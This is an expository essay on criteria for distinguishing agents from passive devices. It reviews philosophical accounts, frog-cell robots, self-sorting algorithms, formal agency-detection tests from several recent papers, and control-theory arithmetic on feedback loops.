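S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each act on the other. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff uses her muscles to end her contact with the ground. Gravity then causes nearly all of her motion, and her fall looks much like that of somebody who slipped, but only the diver caused her own fall. This condition doesn't depend on what supplies the energy. The soaring bird that Rosenblueth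 and colleagues had to class as passive therefore counts as acting, because small movements of its wings change how the wind affects it.

The third condition is normativity, which means that the system regulates its dealings by a standard that it can meet or fail to meet, and that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to five cases:

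| Case | An individual? | Source of the change? | Its own norm? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium's chemical reactions build the membrane that encloses them, and each process in this network would run down without others. Some surroundings are therefore good for the bacterium and others bad for it, regardless of any observer. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-sustaining network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with the environment to help sustain itself. They regard being alive as sufficient for agency but not necessary. A network of habits or of patterns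 of brain activity might sustain itself in the same way, and so might something artificial.

On this view, a hammer is passive and a thermostat is nearly so. The thermostat changes the room's temperature, but it would stay intact on the wall even if the room froze. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimises a fixed function, should not serve as a model of agency. That excludes self-tuning controllers and robots that learn from a score, however much they adapt. A robot made of living cells can't be purely passive, because each cell meets the conditions for agency. It is less clear whether the whole robot does, and if its builders want it to push pellets around a dish, that goal is theirs. Its builders chose its shape, but its material has tendencies of its own, as the wood in Antiphon's bed does.

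The best reply is that self-maintenance is an odd test for having goals of one's own. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low needs charge to move and must move to get charge, so it seems to have at least a small loop of the required kind. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that little is at stake for the robot, because its owner can recharge a flat battery a year later, whereas a starved bacterium is dead. But some tardigrades dry out until their metabolism nearly stops, and revive when they get wet. It would be strange if an animal had goals of its own only because it couldn't be switched off and on again, since these tardigrades would then have none.

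The conditions are also hard to apply without an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports that Simon McGregor criticised the conditions in 2016 as hard to formalise mathematically. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves concede that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition, p, or as an ordinary variable. If so, their second condition depends on an observer, whom they had excluded from the first.

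### Goals as a means of prediction

McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or just something we ascribe to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of a view close to the second, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

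Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics, as when we predict that a dropped stone will fall. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Someone who turns a thermostat up to 22 °C expects the heating to come on, and doesn't need to know whether there is a metal strip or a chip behind the dial. From the intentional stance, we ask what the thing wants and what it has information about, and predict that it will do whatever is sensible given both.

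A chess program shows why the intentional stance is useful. Predicting its next move from the voltages in the computer is hopeless in practice, and working through its code by hand would be little better. But if we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, we can expect it to move its queen out of danger. When it has only one sensible move, we can often name that move. A weak player can also predict that the program will win without knowing how it will do so. The program may follow a completely fixed rule, so a machine can be easiest to predict when we treat it as an agent, even if it never adapts.

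We can describe anything as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth and believes that down is the quickest route. Dennett answers that this adds nothing, because physics already gives the same prediction and much more. The intentional stance works for a thermostat but saves very little effort, because "It wants the room at 20 °C and thinks the room is too cold" is about as long as a description of its design. Dennett counted the thermostat as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires, and he denied that any sharp boundary separates it from a person.

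Critics often object that Dennett's account makes goals a matter of convenience. He replied by imagining Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including how his fingers move as he dials to order some shares. They would still miss a real pattern unless they saw that he could have bought the same shares by dialling differently or sending the order another way. His reply seems right, and it fits the weak sense of goal-direction, in which different routes lead to one result.

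Ohmura and colleagues make a better objection, arguing that predicting behaviour by assigning goals is different from finding the mechanism that causes it, and that whether a thing seems to have goals may depend on how much agency the observer assumes. Not knowing the mechanism is a serious safety problem. Someone who knows only that a thermostat "wants" 20 °C can't predict how cold it must get outside before the heater can't make up for an open window.

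They also argue that a target fixed as an absolute quantity can't be self-determined, because the scale that gives it meaning rests on social agreement. This is less persuasive, because a metal strip bends by the same amount at 20 °C whatever we call that temperature. Their ranking of agency is more useful. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and what they call agent-determinism, in which the agent itself initiates its acts. Most uses of the intentional stance start from the lowest level, while philosophers who write about free will usually mean the highest. A thermostat could have a goal in Dennett's sense without being able to choose it.

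For Dennett, a hammer is passive because attributing goals to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. A thermostat is passive for all practical purposes, though someone who knew nothing about its design might predict its behavior slightly better by treating it as an agent. Whether a robot made of cells is passive depends on the particular robot, and we would have to compare predictions made with and without attributing goals to it. Several researchers, including McGregor, have tried to formalize this comparison mathematically.

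### From rewiring to persuasion

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin moves the question from prediction to control. He places things on a "spectrum of persuadability" by how their behavior can be changed. Someone has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but can simply reset a thermostat's target. A dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to reasons. Levin holds that calling something a "machine" or an "agent" is a proposal about which tools to use on it, not a description of what it really is, and that we test the proposal by trying the tools.

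He objects that people who insist living things are not machines rarely say whether they mean the machines of the last century, those of today or any that engineers could ever build. He adds that they have no good way to classify a body that is half cells and half circuits, and that they don't explain why evolution, a long process of trial and error, should be the only process that can make minds. He largely agrees with the narrower claim that the machines built so far are unlike life, but doesn't expect it to remain true for long.

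Levin's most radical claim is that making a thing and knowing its parts doesn't tell us what it can do, even for simple algorithms. We tend to assume that it does. He finds it ironic that defenders of life's uniqueness accept this assumption about machines, since it is the central claim of the reductionists they oppose.

The first of these two claims is much easier to accept. Knowing the parts of a system is often not enough to predict what it will do, as anyone who has debugged a program can confirm. Saying that the surprises are the beginnings of goals is a further step. Levin's critics can also reply that a gradual scale doesn't erase the difference between its ends, just as dusk doesn't erase the difference between day and night. And we can't infer much about whose goal a thing pursues from the best way to control it. If the owner can replace a thermostat's goal by turning a dial, that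 seems a reason to say the goal was the owner's all along.

The idea has a practical use in biological engineering. In *How do we design with materials that have their own agency?*, Dade-Robertson, Levin and Davies (2023) distinguish inert matter, "active" matter that responds to stimuli, and living cells. They call cells agential matter because cells descend from independent organisms and still solve problems. An engineer can rebuild cells' molecular machinery, but can also send them signals that shape their behaviour and let them do the construction. The article is a call for research and reports no results.

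Developmental biology gives better reasons to take the programme seriously. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) cite two cases in which tissue reached a normal result from an abnormal start. When experimenters scrambled tadpoles' facial features, the features moved to the correct places as the tadpoles turned into frogs. A tail grafted onto an animal's flank remodelled itself into a limb, which suits that position better.

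Synthetic materials have not come close to having goals of their own. *Material-Based Intelligence* (Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most still give simple, pre-programmed responses, such as stiffening when the temperature changes. Baulin and colleagues distinguish passive memory, like a scratch that records an event, from active memory, which changes what the system does next. A bacterium has active memory because chemical marks on its receptors store recent concentrations and adjust its current sensitivity. But Baulin and colleagues concede that the line between "pre-programmed" and "adaptive" is a matter of perspective. Some oil droplets, for example, can propel themselves through complex surroundings along chemical gradients, though nobody has given them an algorithm for it.

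### Robots made of frog cells

In 2020 Levin, Sam Kriegman and two colleagues reported building robots from the cells of frog embryos, each robot less than a millimetre across. A computer program had searched through simulated bodies for ones that would move well. It assembled these bodies from contracting blocks, which stood for heart muscle, and passive blocks, which stood for skin. The researchers then shaped real tissue to match the best designs.

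The following year the group described robots made from skin cells alone. The cells gathered into a ball, grew beating hairs called cilia, and swam. When the researchers cut the ball, it closed up again. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that such cells are genetically normal and behave in unfamiliar ways when free from the influence of their usual neighbours.

Calling a block in the simulation "passive" was a reasonable simplification for a body driven by heart muscle, but it would have been a poor guide to what skin can do without the muscle. The swimming is less surprising given that the skin of a frog embryo normally has cilia, beating hairs that sweep mucus over its surface and are likely to move a loose piece of skin through water. Swimming also doesn't show that the tissue is steering towards anything. The healing is better evidence of a goal, since the ball returns to roughly the same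 shape after different injuries.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Cells are so complicated that an unknown mechanism might explain any surprise. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for surprises in a system with nowhere to hide one. An ordinary sorting program works on a list from outside and moves the numbers until they are in order. They gave each number in a list of 100 its own copy of a rule instead, and ran all the copies at once. They call the numbers cells, and they adapted three textbook methods:

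- In bubble sort, a cell compares itself with its two neighbours. It swaps to the left if it is smaller than its left neighbour, or to the right if it is larger than its right neighbour.
- In insertion sort, a cell can see everything to its left. It swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger and the cells to the left are already in order.
- In selection sort, each cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. It swaps with the occupant if the occupant is larger, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right.

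All three versions sorted the list. Counting both comparisons and swaps as steps, the ordinary bubble program took about 1.5 times as many steps as the bubble version, and the ordinary insertion program took about twice as many as the insertion version. The selection version took about 1.2 times as many steps as the ordinary selection program.

The researchers then damaged some cells. Some of these "frozen" cells couldn't start a swap but could be moved by others, and the others couldn't move at all. The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists sorted by the ordinary programs. Zhang and colleagues also measured what they call delayed gratification, in which a list becomes less orderly for a while and then more orderly than before. Their measure was the net gain in order divided by the size of the setback. For self-sorting bubble lists, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen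 cells to 0.37 with three, and for insertion lists it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They conclude that two of the methods backtrack more when there are obstacles to get round, something William James's iron filings could not do.

Finally, they mixed cells that followed different rules. No cell could detect which rule another was using, but cells with the same rule tended to cluster during the sort. The share of neighbours with matching rules started at 0.5, peaked at 0.72 in mixtures of bubble sort and selection sort, and fell back to 0.5 once the list was in order.

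The clustering is weaker than it looks from those figures. As a control, the researchers gave cells different labels but identical rules, and clustering still peaked at 0.65 for the bubble and selection labels. The real excess for that pair is therefore about 0.07, compared with 0.04 for bubble with insertion and 0.12 for selection with insertion. These differences are statistically significant but modest.

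Speed probably explains most of the remaining clustering. A list of only selection cells needed about 1,100 swaps, while lists of only bubble or only insertion cells each needed nearly 2,500. Fast cells may reach their places early and sit together until slower ones arrive and separate them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used lists with repeated values, in which cells of equal value can stay in any order. The clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that combined fast and slow rules. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, whose speeds are similar, clustering peaked early. They accept that speed can explain the result, but still describe the cells as behaving "as though they have a strong affinity for each other".

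The rules also make the results with frozen cells less surprising. If a bubble list contains one immovable cell, nothing can pass it, so each side sorts itself separately. An error occurs where the left side meets the stuck cell, unless that cell is larger than everything to its left. The chance that a cell in position i is larger than everything to its left is 1/i, which averages about 0.05 over 100 positions. The expected number of errors is therefore 0.95 on the left and the same on the right, or 1.90 in all, and the experiment gave 1.91. Selection cells can swap over long distances, so they can jump the obstacle and leave only the stuck cell out of place. That makes one error, and the experiment gave 1.0.

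Backtracking needs no foresight either. It occurred even when no cell was frozen, and the ordinary programs did it too. Zhang and colleagues stress that no cell checks whether the list is getting more orderly, and they call the rules "purely open-loop". That term is a little misleading, because a cell compares itself with a neighbour, swaps and compares again, which is local feedback. The list reaches the same order from many starting points, so it is goal-directed in the weakest sense, but the programmers chose that goal when they wrote the rules.

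Outside criticism of the study is scarce. A forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, relays podcaster Brett Hall's objection that once each number acts for itself, one is no longer studying the original algorithm. The objection is fair for the clustering, which can't happen in the ordinary version, so decades of familiarity with textbook sorting were little help in predicting it.

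Zhang and colleagues say that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. Their remaining claim is that people who know the rules may still fail to predict the behaviour. The clustering supports this, since it surprised the people who had written the code. But the calculation for the stuck cell shows that the rules can also yield an accurate prediction once somebody thinks to ask the question. It is also immediately clear from the rules that no cell will ever change its value or leave the list, whatever patterns appear.

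Nothing on Levin's continuum is purely passive, but the continuum still allows for treating things as passive. He jokes that nobody should hire a bicycle-maker who delights in the unpredictable, agential side of bicycles, and the same goes for hammers. He would have a heating engineer treat a thermostat as having tiny goals, because resetting the target is easier than rebuilding the device. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who see too much agency in a thing waste effort, while those who see too little predict and control it badly. An engineer who planned a frog-cell robot as a stack of inert blocks would see too little, and might find that a cut meant to separate two parts had healed.

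## Mathematical tests that separate agents from devices

Dennett advised treating a thing as an agent when that helps us predict it. We can make this precise by writing down two ways of predicting a machine, one from rules and one from goals, and checking which predicts the same behaviour better.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this for any system that takes an input and returns an output at each time step. They describe a device by a rule, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and suppose that it usually picks whichever output serves that goal best. Since an observer doesn't know the right rule or goal in advance, the calculation averages over a whole collection of each. M_d is the average probability that the rules gave to the outputs the system actually produced, and M_g is the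 same average for the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The formula has no place for a third answer. It shows which of the two descriptions is better, even when both are bad.

### The grid-world experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated grid, where a yellow triangle moved up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, so the calculation was based only on that path.

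Under the device rules, the next move depended on what was in the cell ahead and the direction of the last move. These inputs give 24 possible contexts and about 10^14 fixed rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents could make mistakes at an unknown rate. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

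| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one, if goals may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
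| The same path, if goals may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, with a gap of 11.5 points compared with 6.9. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a longer path has more moves that could be correctly predicted from a goal.

Other results depend heavily on which possibilities the observer allowed for. A triangle that turns at every wall looks as though it wants to avoid walls. The device explanation scores about 25 points higher than the agent explanation, but the four goals the observer considered didn't include avoiding walls. For the path that changes direction, the answer switches between agent and device depending on whether the observer thinks agents can change their minds.

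On the random path, an observer who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and beat both descriptions. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because it allows no third answer.

### Six identical moves

A smaller case shows how much the answer depends on the observer. Suppose the triangle moves up six times in a row. Each time, the cell ahead is empty and the previous move was also up, so the context never changes. Suppose also that at each step there is one best move for each balloon, and that moving up is best only for the red one. We did the arithmetic for this case ourselves, using the formulas of Orseau and colleagues.

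For a single context with four possible moves, the device formula is

M_d = 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

where n is the total number of moves and n₁ to n₄ count how often each kind occurred. Six upward moves give 3! × 6! / 9! = 1/84. An observer would get the same figure by learning the triangle's habit from scratch. She gives the first upward move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, and the rest 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9, and these multiply to 1/84.

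For a goal that k of the n moves serve, the probability is

(1/3)^(n − k) / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. All six moves serve the red balloon, which gives 1/7. None of them serves any of the other three, which gives 1/5,103 each. Averaging over the four goals,

M_g = 1/4 × (1/7 + 3/5,103) ≈ 1/28

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 3/4.

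A second observer thinks that devices are simpler than that. Her collection has only four rules, "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right", and she gives them equal weight. One of them predicts the whole path with certainty, so M_d is now 1/4. M_g is still about 1/28, so the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 1/8, even though its path is the same.

The two observers disagree more as evidence accumulates. After 20 upward moves, the first is about 95 per cent sure that the triangle is an agent, and the second is about 95 per cent sure that it is a device. The second observer assumes that rules never make mistakes but goal-seekers might, so each move without a mistake makes her more confident that the triangle follows a rule. If she assumed that goal-seekers never made mistakes either, she would give each description a probability of one half, because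 "always goes up" and "always wants the balloon above" predict the same path.

Orseau and colleagues consider a more neutral collection, which contains every rule a computer could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs can work out what a goal-seeker would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description, which limits how strongly any path can count as evidence for "agent". They could penalise slow programs as well, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. To compensate, they suggest lowering the starting weight of the goals, though somebody still has to decide by how much.

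The formula does not depend on whether a system changes its rule. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. Like a chess program, the network is much easier to describe by its goal than by its fixed rule, so it is clearly an agent by this standard. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

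### Changing what an action does

The two observers could settle their disagreement by moving the red balloon. If the triangle turns to follow it, "always up" is wrong. They need to run the experiment because no record of upward moves can show which of them is right.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A test based only on behaviour may still credit the rock with the goal of stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues raise this case against Orseau's approach, and add that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing them by a goal can't be much shorter than listing them.

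They illustrate the method with a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with a probability of 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice instead made the mouse slip the wrong way three times out of four, choosing left would be better, with the same 0.7 probability of finding the cheese.

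The test then runs as follows:

1. Change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the ice or the placing of the cheese, while holding everything else fixed. Record whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes.
2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If it now stops responding to the cheese as well, it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about.

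The mouse's choice counts as a decision, and finding the cheese counts as its goal. The mouse must be able to learn about each change, so the experimenter has to repeat the altered set-up until the mouse's behaviour settles. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would require infinitely many trials.

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained system once its rule is frozen.

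To pass the test, a system must change its rule for choosing actions, not just the actions themselves. A thermostat with a weaker heater keeps the heater on for longer but follows the same rule. A self-tuning controller would revise its parameters, so it seems to pass without help from its designers, at least for changes it can detect. AlphaGo's frozen network fails the test, although Orseau and colleagues consider it a clear agent.

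Including the designers makes the test much less useful for sorting artifacts. Councils would install something else if speed bumps made drivers go faster, and toolmakers would change the hammer's shape if it bent nails. By the same reasoning, a hammer and its makers together form an agent. That is a reasonable description of toolmaking, but the test no longer distinguishes a hammer from a thermostat.

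The wider view matters when designers try to leave a goal out. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a system recommending online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the actual clicks, which would remove its incentive to push people towards more extreme and predictable opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to records of how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how people are influenced would change the predicted clicks, and so change what the system recommends. The system would then be adapting to its influence on people, although the original diagram of the design didn't show this.

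Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their method finds every agent and no false ones. Two of the assumptions are that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can make any part of the set-up respond to its causes in any way. When the assumptions fail, the method can miss real agents or identify false ones. In one of their examples, two agents each control the other's payoff, and the method finds only one of them.

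The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model omits a real decision but includes its effects, the method labels the effects as decisions.

### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every test has this problem. They start from Barandiaran's conditions, which they divide into four, and reason roughly like this:

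1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
2. We can't decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without a prior commitment about what counts as meeting it.
3. The choice of commitment is arbitrary.
4. So any measurement of agency is relative to a set of such commitments, which they call a reference frame.

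They support the second premise one condition at a time. For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or not. For the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues' admission about the choice of variables. For goals, they use the result, from research on inferring goals from behaviour, that a goal that values all outcomes equally fits anything a system could do. An observer needs some further principle to exclude such goals, or a rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

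Adaptation is the most relevant condition for machines that follow fixed rules. A thermostat gives different outputs at 15 °C and 25 °C, so it adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

The second premise is convincing, and the six upward moves illustrate it well. The third is much weaker. The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether we measure it from the carriage or the platform, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and some frames suit a given purpose better than others. Moving the balloon would show that one observer's rules had worked badly for her.

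The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that "nearly all" agents allow several boundaries, that "there exist cases" where the choice of variables matters to the source of action, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. Some systems could therefore still fail a condition in every sensible frame, and a hammer may be one of them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

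Some researchers have tried to define agents without leaving particular choices to the observer. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looked for boundaries in the statistics of small simulated worlds. Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes all the other parts more probable, but notes that soap bubbles also have this property and leaves the definition of goals for later work. The calculation is also too demanding for large systems without heavy approximation.

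### Looking inside the machine

If agency depends on the frame, it isn't an objective feature of the system. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give this as their reason for rejecting Abel's view, and look for agency in how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their activity:

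response now = rule now (input now) + noise

next rule = G (rule now, response now)

G is the procedure that updates the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

They simulated a device of each class and drove all three with the same signals. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. When they plotted its output against a regularly varying input, the curve retraced the same loop. They added slow adjustments to the memristor's sensitivity, which put it in Class III, and the loop drifted. They also swept the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and measured the strength of the response in four-second windows. The response strength settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor and rose for the adaptive one.

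The measurements seem useful for detecting a rule that changes, but the classification still depends on the frame. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its resistance changes while the equations governing it stay the same. The equations governing the adaptive memristor's adjustments also stay the same, so if we count those adjustments as part of its memory, it belongs in Class II too. Floridi and Sanders's engineer, who could see the limiter's software, faced the same choice.

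Kagan and colleagues also classify thermostats inconsistently. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II. The "thermostat" in their simulation switches on a regular schedule regardless of its input, so it is really a timer.

Other proposals test for choice. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three conditions for agency. The present state must leave the action partly undetermined, the action must affect the next state, and the uncertainty of predicting forwards in time must differ from that of predicting backwards. The first condition excludes a simple thermostat, because the temperature determines its action. But many thermostats switch the heater on and off at different temperatures, such as on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. At 20 °C, the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the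 room last crossed. The thermostat therefore appears to have a choice if an observer records only the temperature, but not if the observer also records the position of the switch.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes a deliberate modelling mistake as a check. The paper measures empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a system's choice of actions can convey to something outside it. A system with only one possible action scores 0 bits, however long the experimenter waits. A system that follows an outside schedule also scores 0 bits if the modeller treats the schedule as external, but 1 bit if the modeller mistakes it for the system's choice. Tsiokos acknowledges that all the measures depend on which outcomes and time spans the modeller selects.

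The link between a system and its surroundings can also be strong without serving any purpose. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) flip a single binary element on one side of a boundary and check whether anything changes on the other. They prove that a certain kind of regulation can't succeed unless some information gets through, but they also construct pairs of controllers that transmit information identically and have opposite effects. A thermostat with crossed wires, for example, would respond to temperature as reliably as a normal one, but would heat the room when it is already warm. They conclude that causal coupling alone doesn't measure agency, and they leave the observer to choose where the boundary lies.

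*From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines agency as a system's capacity to affect its own observations by acting. The experiments compare a small neural network's own actions with noise that has the same average, spread and rhythm. They also remove the network's information about its actions, while the actions still take effect, and measure how much worse its predictions become. These are good precautions against mistaking coincidence for influence, but they don't test whether the influence serves a goal.

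Ferreira would score several elements of agency separately, using a record of the system in operation. One score is the share of episodes that began because the system appraised its situation, rather than because it received an instruction or crossed a fixed threshold. A thermostat would presumably score zero, though someone has to decide how complicated a comparison must be to count as an appraisal.

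Ohmura and colleagues give the most mechanistic account. For them, a self-determining agent needs a higher level of organisation that follows its own laws and acts on the physical parts through feedback. They hold that data analysis can establish this only if we already know the causal mechanism. Their account may not depend on the observer's choices, but using it as a test would require a nearly complete understanding of the machine.

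### What it would take to certify a machine as passive

Someone who wants a dependable instrument would like a certificate that it has no agency. Abel and colleagues offer no test, and by their argument anyone issuing such a certificate would have to specify its frame of reference. The other papers' tests differ in what they require and in how much a negative result would prove.

| Test | Data it needs | What a negative result would show |
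|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs, with a list of possible rules and goals | The listed rules predict the record better than the listed goals |
| Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change what actions do, with time to learn | The system's rule didn't respond to the changes tried |
| Kagan and colleagues | A long record of inputs and outputs, or the system's equations | The rule didn't change during the record |
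| *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* | The probabilities of actions and next states in each present state | The action follows from the state, has no effect, or leaves prediction equally uncertain in both directions |
| Tsiokos | A full model of what each action does to the state | No choice of action affects the selected outcome within the selected time |

Simple artifacts are the easiest to certify as non-agents because we can know their whole mechanism. A speed bump can do only one thing, so we know its empowerment is zero over any time span without observing traffic. Likewise, an engineer who had read the complete design of a fixed thermostat could certify that it will never change its rule, which is enough to deny it agency on Kenton's or Kagan's account.

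A single external test can show that a machine is able to adapt, but no number of such tests can rule it out. For example, a thermostat with a learning routine that starts after a year would behave exactly like an ordinary one throughout a month of tests.

Even a perfect certificate that a machine takes no actions wouldn't guarantee that it is predictable. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* uses a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, as its standard example of a system that takes no actions. When swung hard enough, a double pendulum is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting angle soon makes a forecast of its path worthless. We can still be confident that its tip will never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the rods.

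## What control theory proves about fixed, passive and adaptive machines

Control theory is the mathematics of machines with feedback. Some of its theorems show where a machine will settle, while others only rule out certain behavior, such as a double pendulum reaching farther than the combined length of its arms. All of them rest on assumptions about the machine and whatever it is connected to, and the field's best-known failures came from assumptions that had seemed harmless.

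For example, a motor might turn at two revolutions per second for each volt and take about a second to approach a new speed. An operator who wants ten revolutions per second applies five volts. If the motor ages and loses 20 per cent of its response, the same five volts produce only eight revolutions per second, and nothing corrects the error.

### Fixed feedback

Now suppose that a controller measures the speed, subtracts it from the commanded speed, and applies 4.5 volts for each revolution per second of difference. One trip round this loop multiplies a difference by 4.5 × 2 = 9. Engineers call that number the loop gain, L. Once the motor has settled,

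output = L × (command − output)

and therefore

output = L/(1 + L) × command

With L = 9, the motor reaches 90 per cent of the commanded speed, and the operator can allow for this by setting the command a ninth higher. If the motor's response rises by 20 per cent, L becomes 10.8 and the motor reaches 91.5 per cent of the commanded speed; if the response falls by 20 per cent, L becomes 7.2 and the motor reaches 87.8 per cent. A 20 per cent change in the motor's response now changes the speed by only about 2 per cent.

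As with the thermostat, the operator can predict the speed better and the voltage less well. Raising the loop gain L to 99 would cut the effect of the same ageing on the speed to about 0.2 per cent, but because corrections take time to act, a high gain can make the speed unstable. Suppose that the motor responded instantly, and that the controller set its voltage once a second from a reading one second old. Each correction would then multiply the deviation from the settled speed by −L. With L = 9, a deviation of 1 becomes −9, then 81. With L = 1/2, the deviation dies away, but the controller loses most of the accuracy that feedback provided.

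A real motor is less prone to instability because its inertia smooths out fast changes. If the voltage rises and falls in a regular wave, the speed follows in a smaller, delayed wave. At the frequency where the speed lags by half a cycle, each correction arrives when the error has reversed, so it adds to the error. If the wave also gets larger with each pass around the feedback loop, the oscillation grows.

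The simple motor never runs more than a quarter of a cycle late, so no loop gain can make it oscillate. Real machines have further small lags, in an amplifier or a flexible shaft, that designers tend to leave out. A fuller description might be

y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u

where u is the voltage, y is the speed, and s stands for taking a rate of change. The first factor is the simple motor, and the second adds a lag of about an eighth of a second. The speed now runs half a cycle late at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles a second. A standard stability test shows that the loop settles if the controller applies less than 17 volts per unit of error, which means L below 34. The 4.5-volt controller is safe by a factor of nearly four.

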